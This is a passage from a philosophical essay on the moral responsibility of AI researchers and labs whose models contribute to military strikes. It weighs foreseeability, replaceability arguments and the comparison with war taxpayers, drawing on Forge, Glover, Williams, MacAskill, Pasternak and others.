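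Responsibility also depends on risk. People who handle materials for nuclear weapons are far more responsible for later uses than people who handle lumber. The same model can be as harmless as lumber in a law firm but much more dangerous in a targeting cell, so the lab has to assess the risk for each customer. The sensitivity of the data mainly affects B's responsibility, because B tuned the model on military messages and A never handled them.

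Knowledge of the future users, and control over them, counts against the lab more than the other features do. A lab with a defence contract knows the customer and has agreed the terms, even if it cannot see the individual officer, while a developer who publishes open weights does not know who will run them. The lab does have a good argument on the remaining feature, which is whether the software is general or special purpose. B does not have that argument, because tuning the model for a targeting platform made it special purpose.

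Wolf and colleagues treat none of these features as absolute. If one kind of spray paint proved especially useful for large-scale graffiti, and the manufacturer did nothing to discourage that use, they would now see the manufacturer as bearing some responsibility. A lab that discovers its model is unusually good at locating people from intercepted phone calls is in the same position.

### What a developer could foresee

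Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, base their account on knowledge. They hold developers whose systems were never meant for war responsible for uses they could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not they did. In their first example, an evil entity has built a machine that kills a random person whenever you take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. If you know nothing of the machine, you are not to blame for a death your breathing causes. But if you throw a rock at someone's head, you cannot escape responsibility by refusing to think about what will happen.

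Trusilo and Danks argue that conflict use is foreseeable for nearly all civilian AI. Palantir, a software company that serves armed forces, demonstrated a battlefield assistant running on a tuned version of an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, although Trusilo and Danks found no evidence that the group had war in mind. They expect civilian systems to be used in combat, in supporting work such as logistics and intelligence, and in the "gray zone" between peace and war, for example in disinformation campaigns. Because the law of armed conflict lets armies attack things that serve a military purpose, a civilian system may also become a lawful target.

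Developers therefore bear a *prima facie* responsibility, one that stands unless something defeats it. Trusilo and Danks propose three ways to reduce or remove it:

1. Before release, developers should have panels of non-experts and experts use the system for conflict-related tasks, comparing college students with experienced commanders, for instance. The comparison shows how much the system adds to what an untrained person could plan.
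2. They should hide watermarks in the model's weights and its outputs. Anyone who obtained a copy of a misused model could then trace it to its developer, even after someone had retrained it. Trusilo and Danks knew of no such watermarks in weights when they wrote, but saw no obvious technical barrier.
3. They should monitor for conflict-related use and report it to a clearinghouse that the government runs.

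They illustrate this with a disinformation campaign against an election. Activists report the material to the clearinghouse, and a company recognises its hidden watermark in it and learns that somebody has tuned a version of its model for the campaign. The company restricts access and adds the case to its tests for future models.

These measures work against strangers who misuse a model, but they would do little about the strike. The officer works for a paying customer and uses the platform for its intended purpose. Testing would only confirm that the platform works, and a watermark would only identify a model the lab already knows the army runs. Monitoring might help, but the lab would have to report suspected misuse by the government to the government itself. On a classified network, a lab may also be unable to read its own system's warnings, as Anthropic could not read Claude Gov's risk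 scores. The precautions that matter with this kind of customer are deciding whether to sell and on what terms.

A more basic difficulty is that "conflict use" includes translating repair manuals and shooting down missiles aimed at a city. Foreseeing that an army will use a model is different from foreseeing that the army will do something wrong with it, and both are different from foreseeing a particular strike on a particular building.

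Suppose that A, before starting on the long-document work, writes down some estimates for the model's first five years in service. (The numbers are invented.) The chance of some military use is 0.99, since the contract already exists. A puts the chance that the army will use the model to help choose targets at 0.8. If it does, A expects 2,000 strikes, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being clearly unlawful, independently of the others. The chance that the model plays a part in at least one unlawful strike is then:

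0.8 × (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 0.69

A would never have thought of a strike on a courier in a block of flats with forty civilians inside, and if asked how likely one was, might say one in ten million.

Given these numbers, the forty deaths were unforeseeable, but a wrong of the same kind was more likely than not. The first fact does little to excuse A, just as a drug company that knows its product will kill one patient in 10,000 is not excused by not knowing which patient.

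However, the figure of 0.69 proves less than it seems to, because any large army will commit some wrongs over five years, and the firm that supplies its boots could calculate a similar number. The expected number of wrongs is more informative. With the estimates above, it is 1.6 (0.8 × 2,000 ÷ 1,000). Suppose A reads that the army investigated a very similar strike and excused everybody involved, and so raises the chance that a given strike is unlawful to one in 100. The probability of at least one unlawful strike then rises only from 0.69 to 0.80, but the expected number rises tenfold, to 16.

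A should also ask how far the model changes the army's conduct. People who work on military AI often say that better information will mean fewer mistakes. That may be true of each strike, but the model may also lead the army to carry out more strikes. If the army would have carried out 1,000 strikes without the model, two of them unlawful, and carries out 2,000 with it, half as likely to be unlawful, there would still be two unlawful strikes.

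These figures don't settle whether A is to blame, because people may reasonably take risks they foresee. Surgeons know that some of their patients will die, and car makers know that some of their cars will kill. A lab could justify selling to a force that mostly defends cities and prosecutes its own criminals, and A could justify working there. Both would be much harder to justify once they learned that the force lets its criminals off.

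Foreseeability alone also assigns responsibility too far back in the causal chain. D could have guessed that an army would one day use the memory-saving method, since armies follow the civilian literature. But everyone else who published a useful paper that year could have guessed the same about their own work, and D had no particular reason to expect that this paper would lead to more wrongs than the others. At the opposite extreme, B had watched these officers use the platform and could estimate the risk for this unit, while A could only guess at an average for the whole army.

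### Forge's case against designing weapons

In *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007), the philosopher John Forge treats ignorance of the future, which most people see as an excuse, as a reason not to do the work at all. He begins with Mikhail Kalashnikov, who designed the AK-47 rifle in 1946 to protect his country. Sixty years later Kalashnikov told the *Times* that he did not worry when people used his guns for national liberation or defence, but that seeing them used on peaceful people distressed him.

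Forge argues that weapons researchers mainly produce designs, and that designs do not wear out. Enthusiasts still build the onager, a one-armed catapult that the defenders of Syracuse used in 212 BCE. A researcher may design a weapon to repel a wicked invader, only for others to use it in an unjust war after the danger has passed. The physicist Leo Szilard pushed for research on the atomic bomb because he feared that the Nazis would build one first. By 1945 it was clear that Germany had no bomb programme, and Szilard and some of his colleagues urged the US government to demonstrate the weapon on an uninhabited island, but the government dropped it on Japanese cities.

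Forge rejects several arguments that would excuse weapons researchers. He thinks no weapons are purely defensive, since even a missile shield lets an aggressor strike first and then stop the retaliation. Precision bombs do not inherently spare civilians either, because a pilot can aim one at a bridge or at the hospital beside it. Forge answers the argument that nobody gets hurt in the laboratory with what he calls the means principle, which forbids people to knowingly supply others with the means of doing unjustified harm.

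Forge allows exceptions. In *The Morality of weapons research* (2004), he requires a strong assurance that others will use the results only as a just means in a just cause. In 2007 he recommended that scientists refuse weapons research in peacetime and do it only under an immediate threat of aggression. Under his proposal, they would form a collective, keep the patents, license the work to the state until the threat has passed, and have the remaining weapons destroyed. He expected readers to call this utopian.

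Part of Forge's scheme is more practical for AI than for rifles. A lab that hosts its own model can withdraw it when a war ends or turns unjust, but open weights and published methods, like Kalashnikov's rifle design, can't be withdrawn once released. Terms that allow "any lawful use" also fall well short of the assurance Forge asks for, because a lawful strike can still serve an unjust cause.

Forge's argument applies more readily to B than to A. The means principle covers only people who *knowingly* provide the means to harm. If it covered every product that might be used for harm, it would forbid making steel. Forge thinks weapons makers easily meet the knowledge condition because weapons are made to kill people and destroy things. That is the purpose of a targeting platform, but not of a model that lawyers use to read contracts.

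Defenders of military work also argue that refusing has foreseeable results. Weapons take years to develop, and a country that waits for an immediate threat may not have them in time. Szilard began his efforts in 1935, four years before the war in Europe. Forge takes this argument seriously. He imagines a nuclear scientist in a state that a much stronger nuclear power has branded a pariah, and asks whether the scientist should help build a deterrent that the regime might later turn on its neighbours. Future uses are hard to predict whether a researcher agrees or refuses, so uncertainty alone can't settle the choice.

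### Not looking, and not being able to act

If what people know affects how much blame they bear, they have a reason not to find out. Suppose A has heard rumours about how the army uses the model, and stops going to the meetings where colleagues discuss the contract. A's ignorance is wilful, and it is no better an excuse than the rock-thrower's refusal to think about the other person's head. Wolf and colleagues take a similar point from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who extends responsibility to harms that people cause through carelessness. Otherwise, they argue, people could readily excuse their carelessness by saying they didn't know the consequences.

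Not all ignorance is wilful. A researcher may lack security clearance, and a cloud company that declines to open its customers' files is protecting their privacy. One test is whether the person would have inquired if they had expected to welcome the answer. A researcher who reads every report of the model's success in cancer screening, and none about its military uses, fails that test. So does a lab that monitors its commercial customers closely and asks its military customer nothing. It is also becoming harder to claim ignorance now that some of the contracts are public.

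Other researchers know about military uses of their work but can do nothing about them. *From Dual-Use Awareness to Dual-Use Agency*, a 2026 paper, calls this mismatch between ethical responsibility and practical control the "dual-use agency gap". Most efforts to deal with dual use try to make researchers more aware of it and more reflective, but the paper argues that awareness is of little use to people whose institutions give them no say in deployment. It traces the gap to "epistemic distance", the growing separation between where people do AI research and where others deploy it. It proposes modest remedies for the research community as a whole, intended to preserve researchers' ability to contest or refuse military and surveillance uses.

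This is a good criticism of ethics training that tells researchers to think harder without changing their situation, but it is a weaker defence against blame. Lack of control over the officer excuses A for failing to stop the strike. But the complaint is about A's own contribution, which A did control, at least to the extent of choosing what to work on and whether to raise objections.

A company has less right than an individual researcher to cite a lack of control over how its work is used as an excuse, because it can give up that control itself. Google reportedly signed a contract that denies it any right to veto lawful government decisions. Having agreed to that, it could hardly use its lack of a veto as an excuse. A lab employee who had no part in the negotiations could do so more fairly.

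The bioethicist Williams-Jones (2026), in *When Intent Isn't Enough*, suggests asking who is in a position to notice a risk, and what they are able or willing to do about it. No single actor oversees all the uses of a technology, so he divides responsibility among researchers, institutions, funders and governments according to what each can see and change. He also warns that treating dual use as an accusation makes researchers defensive and can create a culture of silence. Such silence would be harmful in the strike case, where B is the person at the lab or the contractor most likely to notice trouble. If B saw officers accept high civilian tolls in testing and said nothing, B bears a great deal of responsibility. If B did speak up but nobody at the company had the job of listening, much of that responsibility moves to the managers who set up the company that way.

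## The argument that someone else would do the work

Suppose B had spoken up, found that nobody would listen, and resigned. The contractor would have advertised the post within days, a new engineer would have carried on tuning the platform, and the forty people in the building would probably have died anyway. An engineer who stays can therefore argue as follows:

1. Taking a job is wrong only if it makes things worse than they would otherwise have been.
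2. If I turn this job down, someone else will take it and do the same work.
3. So the same harm will happen whether I take it or not.
4. So it is not wrong for me to take it.

Governments make a similar argument about arms exports. In 2014 the Hong Kong police used British tear gas against pro-democracy protesters, and the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called its origin "a rather immaterial point" because the police could have bought the gas from the United States. The political theorist James Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the "inconsequence argument". Its first premise is a version of consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its results. For AI researchers, the second premise is a prediction that someone else would do the work, and its truth varies from job to job.

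### George and the bandits

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man called George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and has poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist offers him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man replies that the research will continue without him, and the post will go to a contemporary who is likely to pursue it with more zeal.

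A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total welfare they produce, will tell George to accept the job. Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, objects that a utilitarian must also find this answer obvious. He argues that utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what other people do. The case for George taking the job is stronger than the four-step argument, because he would slow the research down. A lab that says a less careful company would otherwise win the army's contract is making this stronger argument, so it needs to show that it is more careful.

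Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" starts with a scientist who accepts weapons work because someone else would do it anyway, while agreeing that it would be better if nobody did it. If this excuse works for the scientist, it seems to work for a hired killer or a police torturer, since somebody will always take those jobs too. Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion, yet people who judge acts only by their consequences find it difficult to say where the reasoning goes wrong.

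Glover distinguishes this excuse from the claim that one person's share is too small to matter. He imagines a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. They feel some guilt, so the next week each bandit takes a single bean from each of the hundred plates. Nobody can taste the loss of one bean, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes the passage, in which the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm". Glover concludes that when a hundred such acts add up to a noticeable harm, each act has done a hundredth of it. On this principle of divisibility, if 4,000 people had contributed equally to a model that caused forty deaths, each would be responsible for a hundredth of a death.

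But this does not refute the second premise. Every villager keeps a bean if one bandit stays at home, whereas if A stays at home, the gang recruits another bandit and the villagers keep nothing.

### Taking a harmful job on purpose

The calculation behind the argument is a subtraction:

difference I make = harm if I take the job − harm if I do not

The difference someone makes by taking a job is the outcome if they take it minus the outcome if they don't, which includes whatever their replacement would do. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, William MacAskill (2013) applies this to good jobs. If an aid worker saves ten lives a week and the next candidate would have saved nine, the aid worker makes a difference of one life a week. MacAskill argues that harmful jobs can also do less harm than they appear to. He concludes that someone who wants to do good should often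 take a well-paid but "morally controversial" job and give the money away, rather than take a harmless job that pays less.

In his main example, Sophie considers becoming an engineer at a petrochemical company. If she declines, someone else takes the job and the company emits at least as much carbon dioxide. Taking the job therefore makes nobody worse off, and her donations make some people better off.

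A wheat speculator is in a more difficult position, because she trades differently from her replacement and so harms different people. MacAskill thinks she may still take the job if she does less harm than the replacement would. If she does at least as much, he thinks the harm must be an unintended side effect and her donations must do far more good.

A model trained by a different researcher would make different mistakes and lead officers to target different buildings. This makes military AI unlike oil, whose emissions affect everyone whichever company produces it. Even if the number of deaths stayed the same, some of the victims would have lived if the first researcher had declined the work.

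MacAskill's defence of controversial careers covers work in the arms industry but excludes "reprehensible" careers such as hit man or concentration camp guard. He accepts that people may burn out, or may adopt their colleagues' values and keep the money instead of donating it. His defence doesn't justify a researcher who keeps the salary, since without the donations it shows at most that taking the job does no extra harm.

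One of Glover's test cases is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, used the profits to save the lives of 1,200 Jews, and deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. Most people admire him for staying. AI researchers could hardly copy his methods, though, because a model they had secretly made worse at following long documents might send an officer to the wrong building. Glover adds that a scientist who takes weapons work in order to do it slowly must constantly deceive others, and may find that the habit spreads to the rest of life.

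A writer on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre suspects that the idea of replaceability leads MacAskill to overlook avoiding harm as a reason to choose a harmless career. The writer cites a Wall Street veteran who thought that everyone in mortgage securitisation together would have to give away more than they had ever earned to undo the damage. MacAskill can answer that the whole industry caused that damage, and that one trader's departure would have prevented very little of it.

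### How replaceable a researcher is

How much difference it makes to decline military work depends on what happens afterwards. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, points out that comparing yourself with your replacement is too simple, because the replacement also leaves a vacancy, which someone else leaves a job to fill, and so on. Todd calls this the Iteration Effect and argues that we have to consider every step in the chain. Suppose A declines, the lab hires a programmer from a hospital software company, and that company recruits a graduate who would have taught physics. The lab would lose very little, but a school would lose a teacher. If the lab instead hired from a rival that sells to the same army, the army would lose something at both companies.

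Todd and MacAskill helped to found 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. In the group's *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), Todd apologised for having presented too simply the idea that someone else would do the work, including as a partial defence of harmful jobs. A post may stay empty, the best candidate may be much better than the next, and even if replaceability halves the harm a person causes, the remaining harm can still be large. An interview, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), defines a replaceability factor as the difference a person really makes divided by the difference they appear to make. It is 0 for someone whom an employer can replace perfectly and 1 for someone it can't replace at all. Todd's rough guess for the effect of supply and demand was an average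 of 0.5.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that two years of improvements to the lab's models lead to two unlawful strikes that would not otherwise have happened, with forty deaths in each. A is responsible for 0.5% of the improvement and a senior researcher for 5%. If A declines the job, the lab fills it after three months with someone who achieves 10% less. The senior researcher's post would stay empty for a year, and the eventual recruit would achieve half as much. The replaceability factor is then:

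(months vacant + skill gap × remaining months) ÷ 24

| | A | Senior researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the improvement | 0.5% | 5% |
| Share of the 80 deaths | 0.4 | 4 |
| Replaceability factor | (3 + 0.1 × 21) ÷ 24 ≈ 0.21 | (12 + 0.5 × 12) ÷ 24 = 0.75 |
| Expected deaths avoided by declining | 0.085 | 3 |

The senior researcher contributes ten times as much as A but makes about 35 times as much difference. The calculation is crude because it assumes that deaths rise in proportion to the model's quality. In practice, a small improvement might have no effect on the army's conduct, or it might be enough to persuade officers to trust the model.

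The assumption about vacancies matters most. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, notes that many firms, such as the trading firm Jane Street, have no fixed number of posts and hire every qualified person they can find. If the lab hires like that, A's refusal leaves it one researcher short for the whole two years, and A's figure rises from 0.085 to 0.4. Todd said in 2020 that AI safety research worked roughly this way, since groups such as DeepMind and OpenAI had more money than suitable candidates. Where that is still true, C is harder to replace than A, both in preventing harm and in helping to make the model fit to sell.

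The figure also rises if the lab hires A's replacement from a rival. If that rival sells to the same army and takes just as long to find its own replacement, who is also 10% worse, the army loses about 40% of A's contribution instead of 21%. The figure falls if the lab has more good ideas than computing power to test them, because one researcher more or fewer would then make little difference. If A declined this job only to join a rival with the same contract terms, the army would lose almost nothing.

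These numbers can also be used to test MacAskill's defence. *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, a more cautious 80,000 Hours article that he co-wrote, advises against careers whose direct effects are seriously harmful, even for people who think they would be replaced. It lists weapons development among the jobs to avoid, but says the list does not rest on thorough research. Its rough guide is that the benefits should be about a hundred times as large as the harms, or perhaps two to five times if the harms are only a side effect. It estimates that giving $50,000 a year to the Against Malaria Foundation saves about seven lives a year.

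If A gave that much for two years, A would save 14 lives for an expected 0.085 lost, a ratio of about 165. For the senior researcher the ratio would be less than five. So A's donations would meet the stricter standard, while the senior researcher's would meet only the more lenient one. This assumes that neither could give as much from a harmless job. AI researchers can earn high salaries at companies that sell nothing to armies, so for most of them military work would add little to what they could donate.

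### Wrongs by one's own hand

These calculations all assume the first premise, and there are good reasons to reject it. 80,000 Hours points out that if a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong to shoot the victim yourself first.

Christensen describes a similar case from the philosopher Victor Tadros, who adapted another of Williams's examples. In the original, a soldier will shoot twenty villagers unless a traveller called Jim shoots one of them, and Williams thought Jim probably should. In Tadros's version, the soldier plans to kill only one villager and offers Jim some jellybeans to do it for him. The villager will die either way, but Jim would clearly be wrong to accept.

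So it can be wrong to do something that leaves nobody worse off. A's salary might seem to be just a larger reward than the jellybeans, but A does not kill anyone or intend anyone's death. Christensen notes that many arms exporters are in the same position. Their plan succeeds once the customer pays, even if rebels blow up the weapons the next day. The jellybean case therefore counts heavily against an assassin and much less against a researcher. B is somewhere between them, because B meant to help officers kill people, though only lawful targets.

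Williams's idea of special responsibility is broader because it also covers people who contribute indirectly. Glover discusses a version from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, in which a brave person lets lies come into the world, but not through him. Glover objects that other people may suffer when someone refuses to take part in a wrong. If George refuses the post and the zealous chemist takes it, the eventual victims of the faster research suffer for the sake of George's integrity.

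This is a fair criticism of George, but it doesn't apply to the ordinary excuse. People who make that excuse claim that refusing would change nothing, in which case it wouldn't harm the victims. In the example with invented numbers, A's refusal would even help them slightly. A would be the one worse off, because A would have to find another job. How much people should give up to avoid taking part in a wrong is a difficult question, but it is separate from whether refusing would be futile.

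### Many offers and many refusals

Glover thinks consequentialists do best to look at side effects. A scientist who accepts weapons work makes it slightly more respectable among colleagues, while one who refuses on principle may help to change their attitudes and can criticise the work without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who refuses can also look for more useful research, which the other applicants might not have done. Glover admits these effects are sometimes too weak to matter, as for a scientist with a large family, no influence and few other prospects. Williams thought they made no difference in George's case, because George was too obscure. They would matter more for the senior researcher, whose refusal others in the field would notice.

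Christensen also tries to answer the inconsequence argument on consequentialist grounds, by considering what arms sales express. People whose government abuses them may see that a foreign state is willing to arm it, apparently without caring what happens to them, and they can reasonably feel insulted. Christensen calls this an expressed harm. One country's sale replaces another's, but each country's offer to sell adds a further insult. Britain, for example, has invited Bahrain and Saudi Arabia to its arms fair in London, and the invitation is an insult even if their governments buy everything elsewhere.

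By this reasoning, each AI company that accepted "lawful operational use" in May added something by doing so, even though others accepted it too. But the insult matters little compared with forty deaths, and Christensen accepts that larger benefits could outweigh it. The insult is also much easier to attribute to a lab than to an employee like A, because nobody near the building had ever heard of A.

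His more damaging point is that a sale can make a difference even when there are other sellers, because an extra seller may lower the price and leave the buyer with money for more weapons. He says that to rule this out, a seller would need to know what the others were offering, in what quantities, when and at what price. Competition among AI companies also affects the terms of a sale. A ministry with one possible supplier might have to accept a ban on using its product in autonomous weapons, but a ministry with seven can look elsewhere. Each lab that signs and says its rivals would have signed anyway makes it easier for the ministry to tell those rivals that someone else will sign if they don't.

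A further objection is that every candidate can use the same excuse. If thirty qualified people all want the twenty posts on a targeting project, each can truthfully say that someone else would do the work, but only because the others are willing. One response is to ask what would happen if everyone behaved that way. Glover reports that the philosopher David Lyons replies by describing the behaviour more fully, so that the question becomes what would happen if everyone took such a job when an equally good candidate would otherwise take it. Nothing would change, so the question does not refute the excuse.

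Whether a refusal leaves a post empty depends on how many other candidates refuse. With thirty candidates for twenty posts, the first ten refusals have no effect, and each one after that leaves a post empty. Suppose a candidate thinks there is a one in four chance that at least ten of the others will refuse. The candidate's own refusal then has a one in four chance of leaving a post empty, so on average it leaves a quarter of a post empty. A public refusal may also make others more likely to refuse. Glover calls such effects spirals and compares them to a run on a currency, in which each sale weakens confidence and encourages the next. He warns that nobody can predict when a spiral will start. Historical evidence would be needed to show whether employers have managed to replace people who refused.

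### Choosing a job and taking the blame

People often say that whether someone else would do the work matters for deciding what to do, but not for deciding who is to blame. *If I don’t do it somebody else will*, a column on the website Butterflies and Wheels, replies to Tony Blair, who had defended British arms sales in 2002 by saying that someone else would supply the arms. In the column's example, some young men come across an old man on his own, and one of them is determined to rob him and can't be talked out of it. If one of the others commits the robbery instead, he is plainly not blameless.

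A researcher's share of responsibility for what happened doesn't seem smaller just because someone else would have done the same work. The researcher's improvement went into the model, and the person who might have replaced them contributed nothing. If we subtracted what a replacement would have done from each person's share, a lab could fill every post with replaceable people, and none of them would be responsible for what they made together.

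Even so, whether A chose rightly and whether A is to blame are not entirely separate questions. If A was right to take the job, it is hard to see why anyone should blame A for taking it. Nobody should blame Jim for shooting one villager to save nineteen, although he did shoot him. So replaceability can remove blame indirectly, by justifying the choice. But as Gardner argues about the burglar's tools, what would have happened otherwise justifies an act only if the person acted partly to avoid that outcome.

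Christensen similarly distinguishes exporters who sell only when they expect to make no difference from exporters who would sell regardless. He also describes an official who approves a sale without looking at the evidence. The sale turns out to make no difference, but the official still seems to have acted wrongly. A researcher who learns only after the strike that there were thirty applicants for the job is in much the same position, because the other applicants played no part in the decision to take it. A researcher who knew about them beforehand, and took the job to argue against "any lawful use" terms from inside, has a real defence. Psychologists have tested in the laboratory how readily people accept the excuse, but wide acceptance would not show that it is sound.

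How replaceable people are also affects how bad their choice was. Suppose that A and the senior researcher both knew the invented figures and both took their jobs. The senior researcher gave up the chance to prevent about three deaths, while A gave up less than a one-in-ten chance of preventing one death. The senior researcher's decision was much worse, by a wider margin than the difference in their contributions would suggest. The sensible position is that a replacement doesn't reduce a person's share in the harm, but can make the decision to contribute less wrong, to the extent that the person knew about the replacement and cared.

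Being easy to replace therefore weakens A's case for resigning, but A still shares responsibility for what the model does. Being replaceable also gives A a reason to act differently from the replacement. If A takes the job to keep it from someone less scrupulous, but then objects to nothing that person would have accepted, A loses the only justification for taking it.

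## The comparison with taxpayers

A also pays taxes. Suppose the officer serves in the US armed forces. Some of A's income tax then helped to pay for the missile that killed the forty people, and so did some of the income tax of A's neighbour, a dentist. Hardly anyone thinks the dentist shares the blame for the strike, so A may ask why a researcher should. The argument is:

1. Taxpayers knowingly help to pay for wars, and armies commit serious wrongs in some of them.
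2. Taxpayers are not to blame for those wrongs.
3. A researcher whose general work ends up in the same wars contributes in much the same way.
4. So the researcher is not to blame either.

The argument also works in reverse, so someone who is sure that A is to blame and accepts the third step has to blame the dentist as well. Some people are willing to do that. Others reject the third step because they think paying for an army differs from building things for it.

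### Refusing to pay for a war

The American writer Henry David Thoreau spent a night in jail for refusing to pay a tax. In "Civil Disobedience" (1849), an essay against slavery and the war with Mexico, he wrote that he must not lend himself "to the wrong which I condemn". According to New Politics' *On War Tax Resistance*, Thoreau noticed that nobody can abstain from a tax, because people either pay it and collaborate with the state or refuse and defy it.

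John Fuller, a Quaker, asked what difference there was in principle between killing a man in war and paying somebody else to kill him. Bica (2022) quotes Fuller with approval in *Conscientious objection to military taxation* and holds that people who finance a war share moral responsibility with the soldiers who fight it. But a person who hires a killer chooses the killing, whereas a taxpayer pays for everything the government does and has no say in whom the army attacks.

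According to *Meet the Americans refusing to pay their taxes in protest* (Munis, 2026), perhaps 200,000 Americans withheld a 10% tax on telephone service that helped to pay for the Vietnam War. Ed Hedemann, whom Munis interviewed, refused to join the army after he received a draft notice, then decided it would be inconsistent to pay for other people to go. He estimates that he has withheld $85,000 in federal income tax since 1970, and he gives that money to charities instead. The wars in Gaza and Iran have revived the practice. The National War Tax Resistance Coordinating Committee, which advises resisters, used to hold a couple of online workshops a year for 20 to 25 people. In recent tax seasons it has held one every other week for 100 to 500 people.

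Boehm (2026), a reporter at the libertarian magazine Reason, describes in *Trump's Illegal War in Iran Is Financed by Your Taxes* how he stopped his employer from withholding federal income tax from his pay. He doesn't expect the government to miss the money and calls his decision moral rather than fiscal. Nathan Robinson of the magazine Current Affairs went further and wrote that all Americans were complicit because they had paid their government to kill Iranian schoolgirls. Jacobin's *We Aren't All Complicit in US Warmongering* replied that people who neither supported the war nor conspired in it aren't complicit.

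Jacobin's definition is too narrow, because it would excuse a gun dealer who sells to a murderer without caring about the victim. Robinson's is too broad, because it relies on the payment alone and ignores how little choice taxpayers had. Varoufakis (2026), in *On Iran and the left*, argues more modestly that because Western taxes fund the bombs, people in the West have a special duty to stop their own governments. They could have that duty without being to blame for anything so far.

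The usual reason for paying taxes is democratic. The philosopher Pogge (2007), writing on the website AskPhilosophers, noted that nearly everyone objects to something in the budget, from opera subsidies to nuclear weapons. If we all withheld the part we disliked, there would be little point in voting. Pogge therefore thinks that citizens have a moral reason to pay even for policies they consider wrong. The reason is weaker in less democratic countries, and a grave enough wrong can override it. He thinks there is a good case that Germans were no longer morally permitted to pay any tax after Hitler attacked Poland.

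Pogge's reason has less force than usual in the case of Iran. Healy (2026) notes in *Want to stop the Iran war?* that the war had cost over $40 billion by October and that Congress had never passed a specific appropriation for it. Pogge's reason does not help A at all, because voters, through Congress, decided how much tax A owes but not that A should work at this lab. Deferring to an elected government means not obstructing it, and A could do that equally well in another job.

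### Blame and the cost of repair

The political philosophers Anna Stilz and Avia Pasternak both think that citizens bear some responsibility for their state's wrongs, including wrongs they opposed. Neither means that citizens who opposed a wrong are to blame for it. Stilz distinguishes "blame-responsibility" from "task-responsibility", a duty to help repair a situation that a person may not have caused.

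Stilz argues that people need a state to secure their basic right to freedom. If a democratic state does this credibly, its citizens have authorised it, even if they never agreed to join. They must therefore help repair the damage when the state makes a reasonable decision that turns out to be badly mistaken. She worries that states would otherwise be "responsibility-laundering machines", doing grave harm for which nobody is liable.

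In *Two Failed Accounts of Citizen Responsibility for State Action*, Steinhoff answers Stilz with an imaginary Philosopher's Protection Agency, which protects him without his consent and does it better than the state. The agency reasonably but wrongly concludes that his neighbour has bought a gun to kill him, and takes the gun away. If Stilz's reasoning covered the agency, Steinhoff would owe the neighbour compensation, although he never authorised anything. He also thinks her task-responsibility is usually redundant, because citizens who have a duty to obey the law must pay reparations if the law requires them, whether or not their state did any harm. Stilz replies that if the state has no reparations scheme, citizens have a duty to campaign for one.

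In *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* (2021), Pasternak instead extends Kutz's idea of a participatory intention to citizenship. People who vote, obey the law and generally mean to support their state are doing their part in what it does, even when they hate a particular policy. They therefore share a duty to repair the harm it causes, whether or not they are to blame. But she does not think the tax payments themselves create this duty. In a post about the war in Afghanistan on Oxford University Press's blog, she says that holding people responsible because the state spent money it took from them seems to add insult to injury. So even Pasternak, who asks a great deal of citizens, would not accept Robinson's argument.

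Pasternak's view has a serious drawback, which Schwenkenbecher illustrates with Spain in *Comments on Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States*. In 2003, polls found that more than 90% of Spaniards rejected their government's decision to join the war in Iraq, but on her view the state could still charge them for compensation. Pasternak exempts people whose participation is not genuine because the state forces them to take part, deceives them, or treats them in ways that leave them deeply alienated from it. Schwenkenbecher objects that this may also exempt career criminals and people whose alienation comes from conspiracy theories, while honest protesters have to pay.

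The main difficulty for both theories is that people don't choose their state, and this doesn't apply to A, who chose the lab. One of Pasternak's examples is a pacifist scientist much like Kutz's Miriam, and A resembles that scientist more than a Spanish protester does. A also can't claim to be an unwilling participant who would leave if possible, because A can leave. Rejecting Pasternak's view of citizens therefore does not free A from responsibility. If the lab owes something to the families of the forty people, A has a stronger duty to share that cost than the dentist has to share the state's costs.

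### Paying for an army and building for it

The third step of A's argument depends on how alike the two contributions are.

| | Taxpayer | A and C | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law require it? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cost of stopping | Penalties, or a life on a low income | A change of employer | A change of post or employer | Too late to stop |
| Size and uniqueness | Minute; one person's money is like another's | Small but skilled | Larger and skilled | Possibly large, but remote |
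| Knowledge | Knows of wars in general | Know of the contract | Knows the platform and its users | Knew of no military user |
| Pay | Pays | Receive a salary | Receives a salary for this work | Receives nothing from the lab |
| Influence over use | A vote | A voice inside the lab | A voice on the project | None |
| Earmarked for military use? | Mostly not | No | Yes | No |

Taxpayers' best excuse is that the law compels them. In the United States, wilful refusal to pay is a misdemeanour, punishable by a fine of up to $25,000 and, in rare cases, up to a year in prison. According to the National War Tax Resistance Coordinating Committee, which Boehm quotes, only two war tax resisters have ever gone to jail for not paying, in 1949 and 2005. Most can expect only threatening letters, interest and perhaps a deduction from their wages. The government generally has ten years to collect, and that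 limit has wiped out most of one elderly resister's debt, according to a New York Times report relayed in TaxProf Blog's *They Want to Stop Paying Taxes as a Protest* (2026).

But it is hard to keep out of the government's reach for long. Hedemann gave up salaried work, pays his bills by money order and owns neither a house nor a car. Other resisters deliberately earn less than $15,750 a year, the level at which a single person under 65 has to file a return. One of them, a part-time farm worker, told Munis that she could do it only because her family supports her and she has no student debt.

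No law requires anyone to work for an AI lab. A researcher could resign and would probably find another well-paid job, though one whose visa depended on the post might have to leave the country. Thoreau's taxpayer must either collaborate with the state or defy it, but a researcher can abstain by working on something else.

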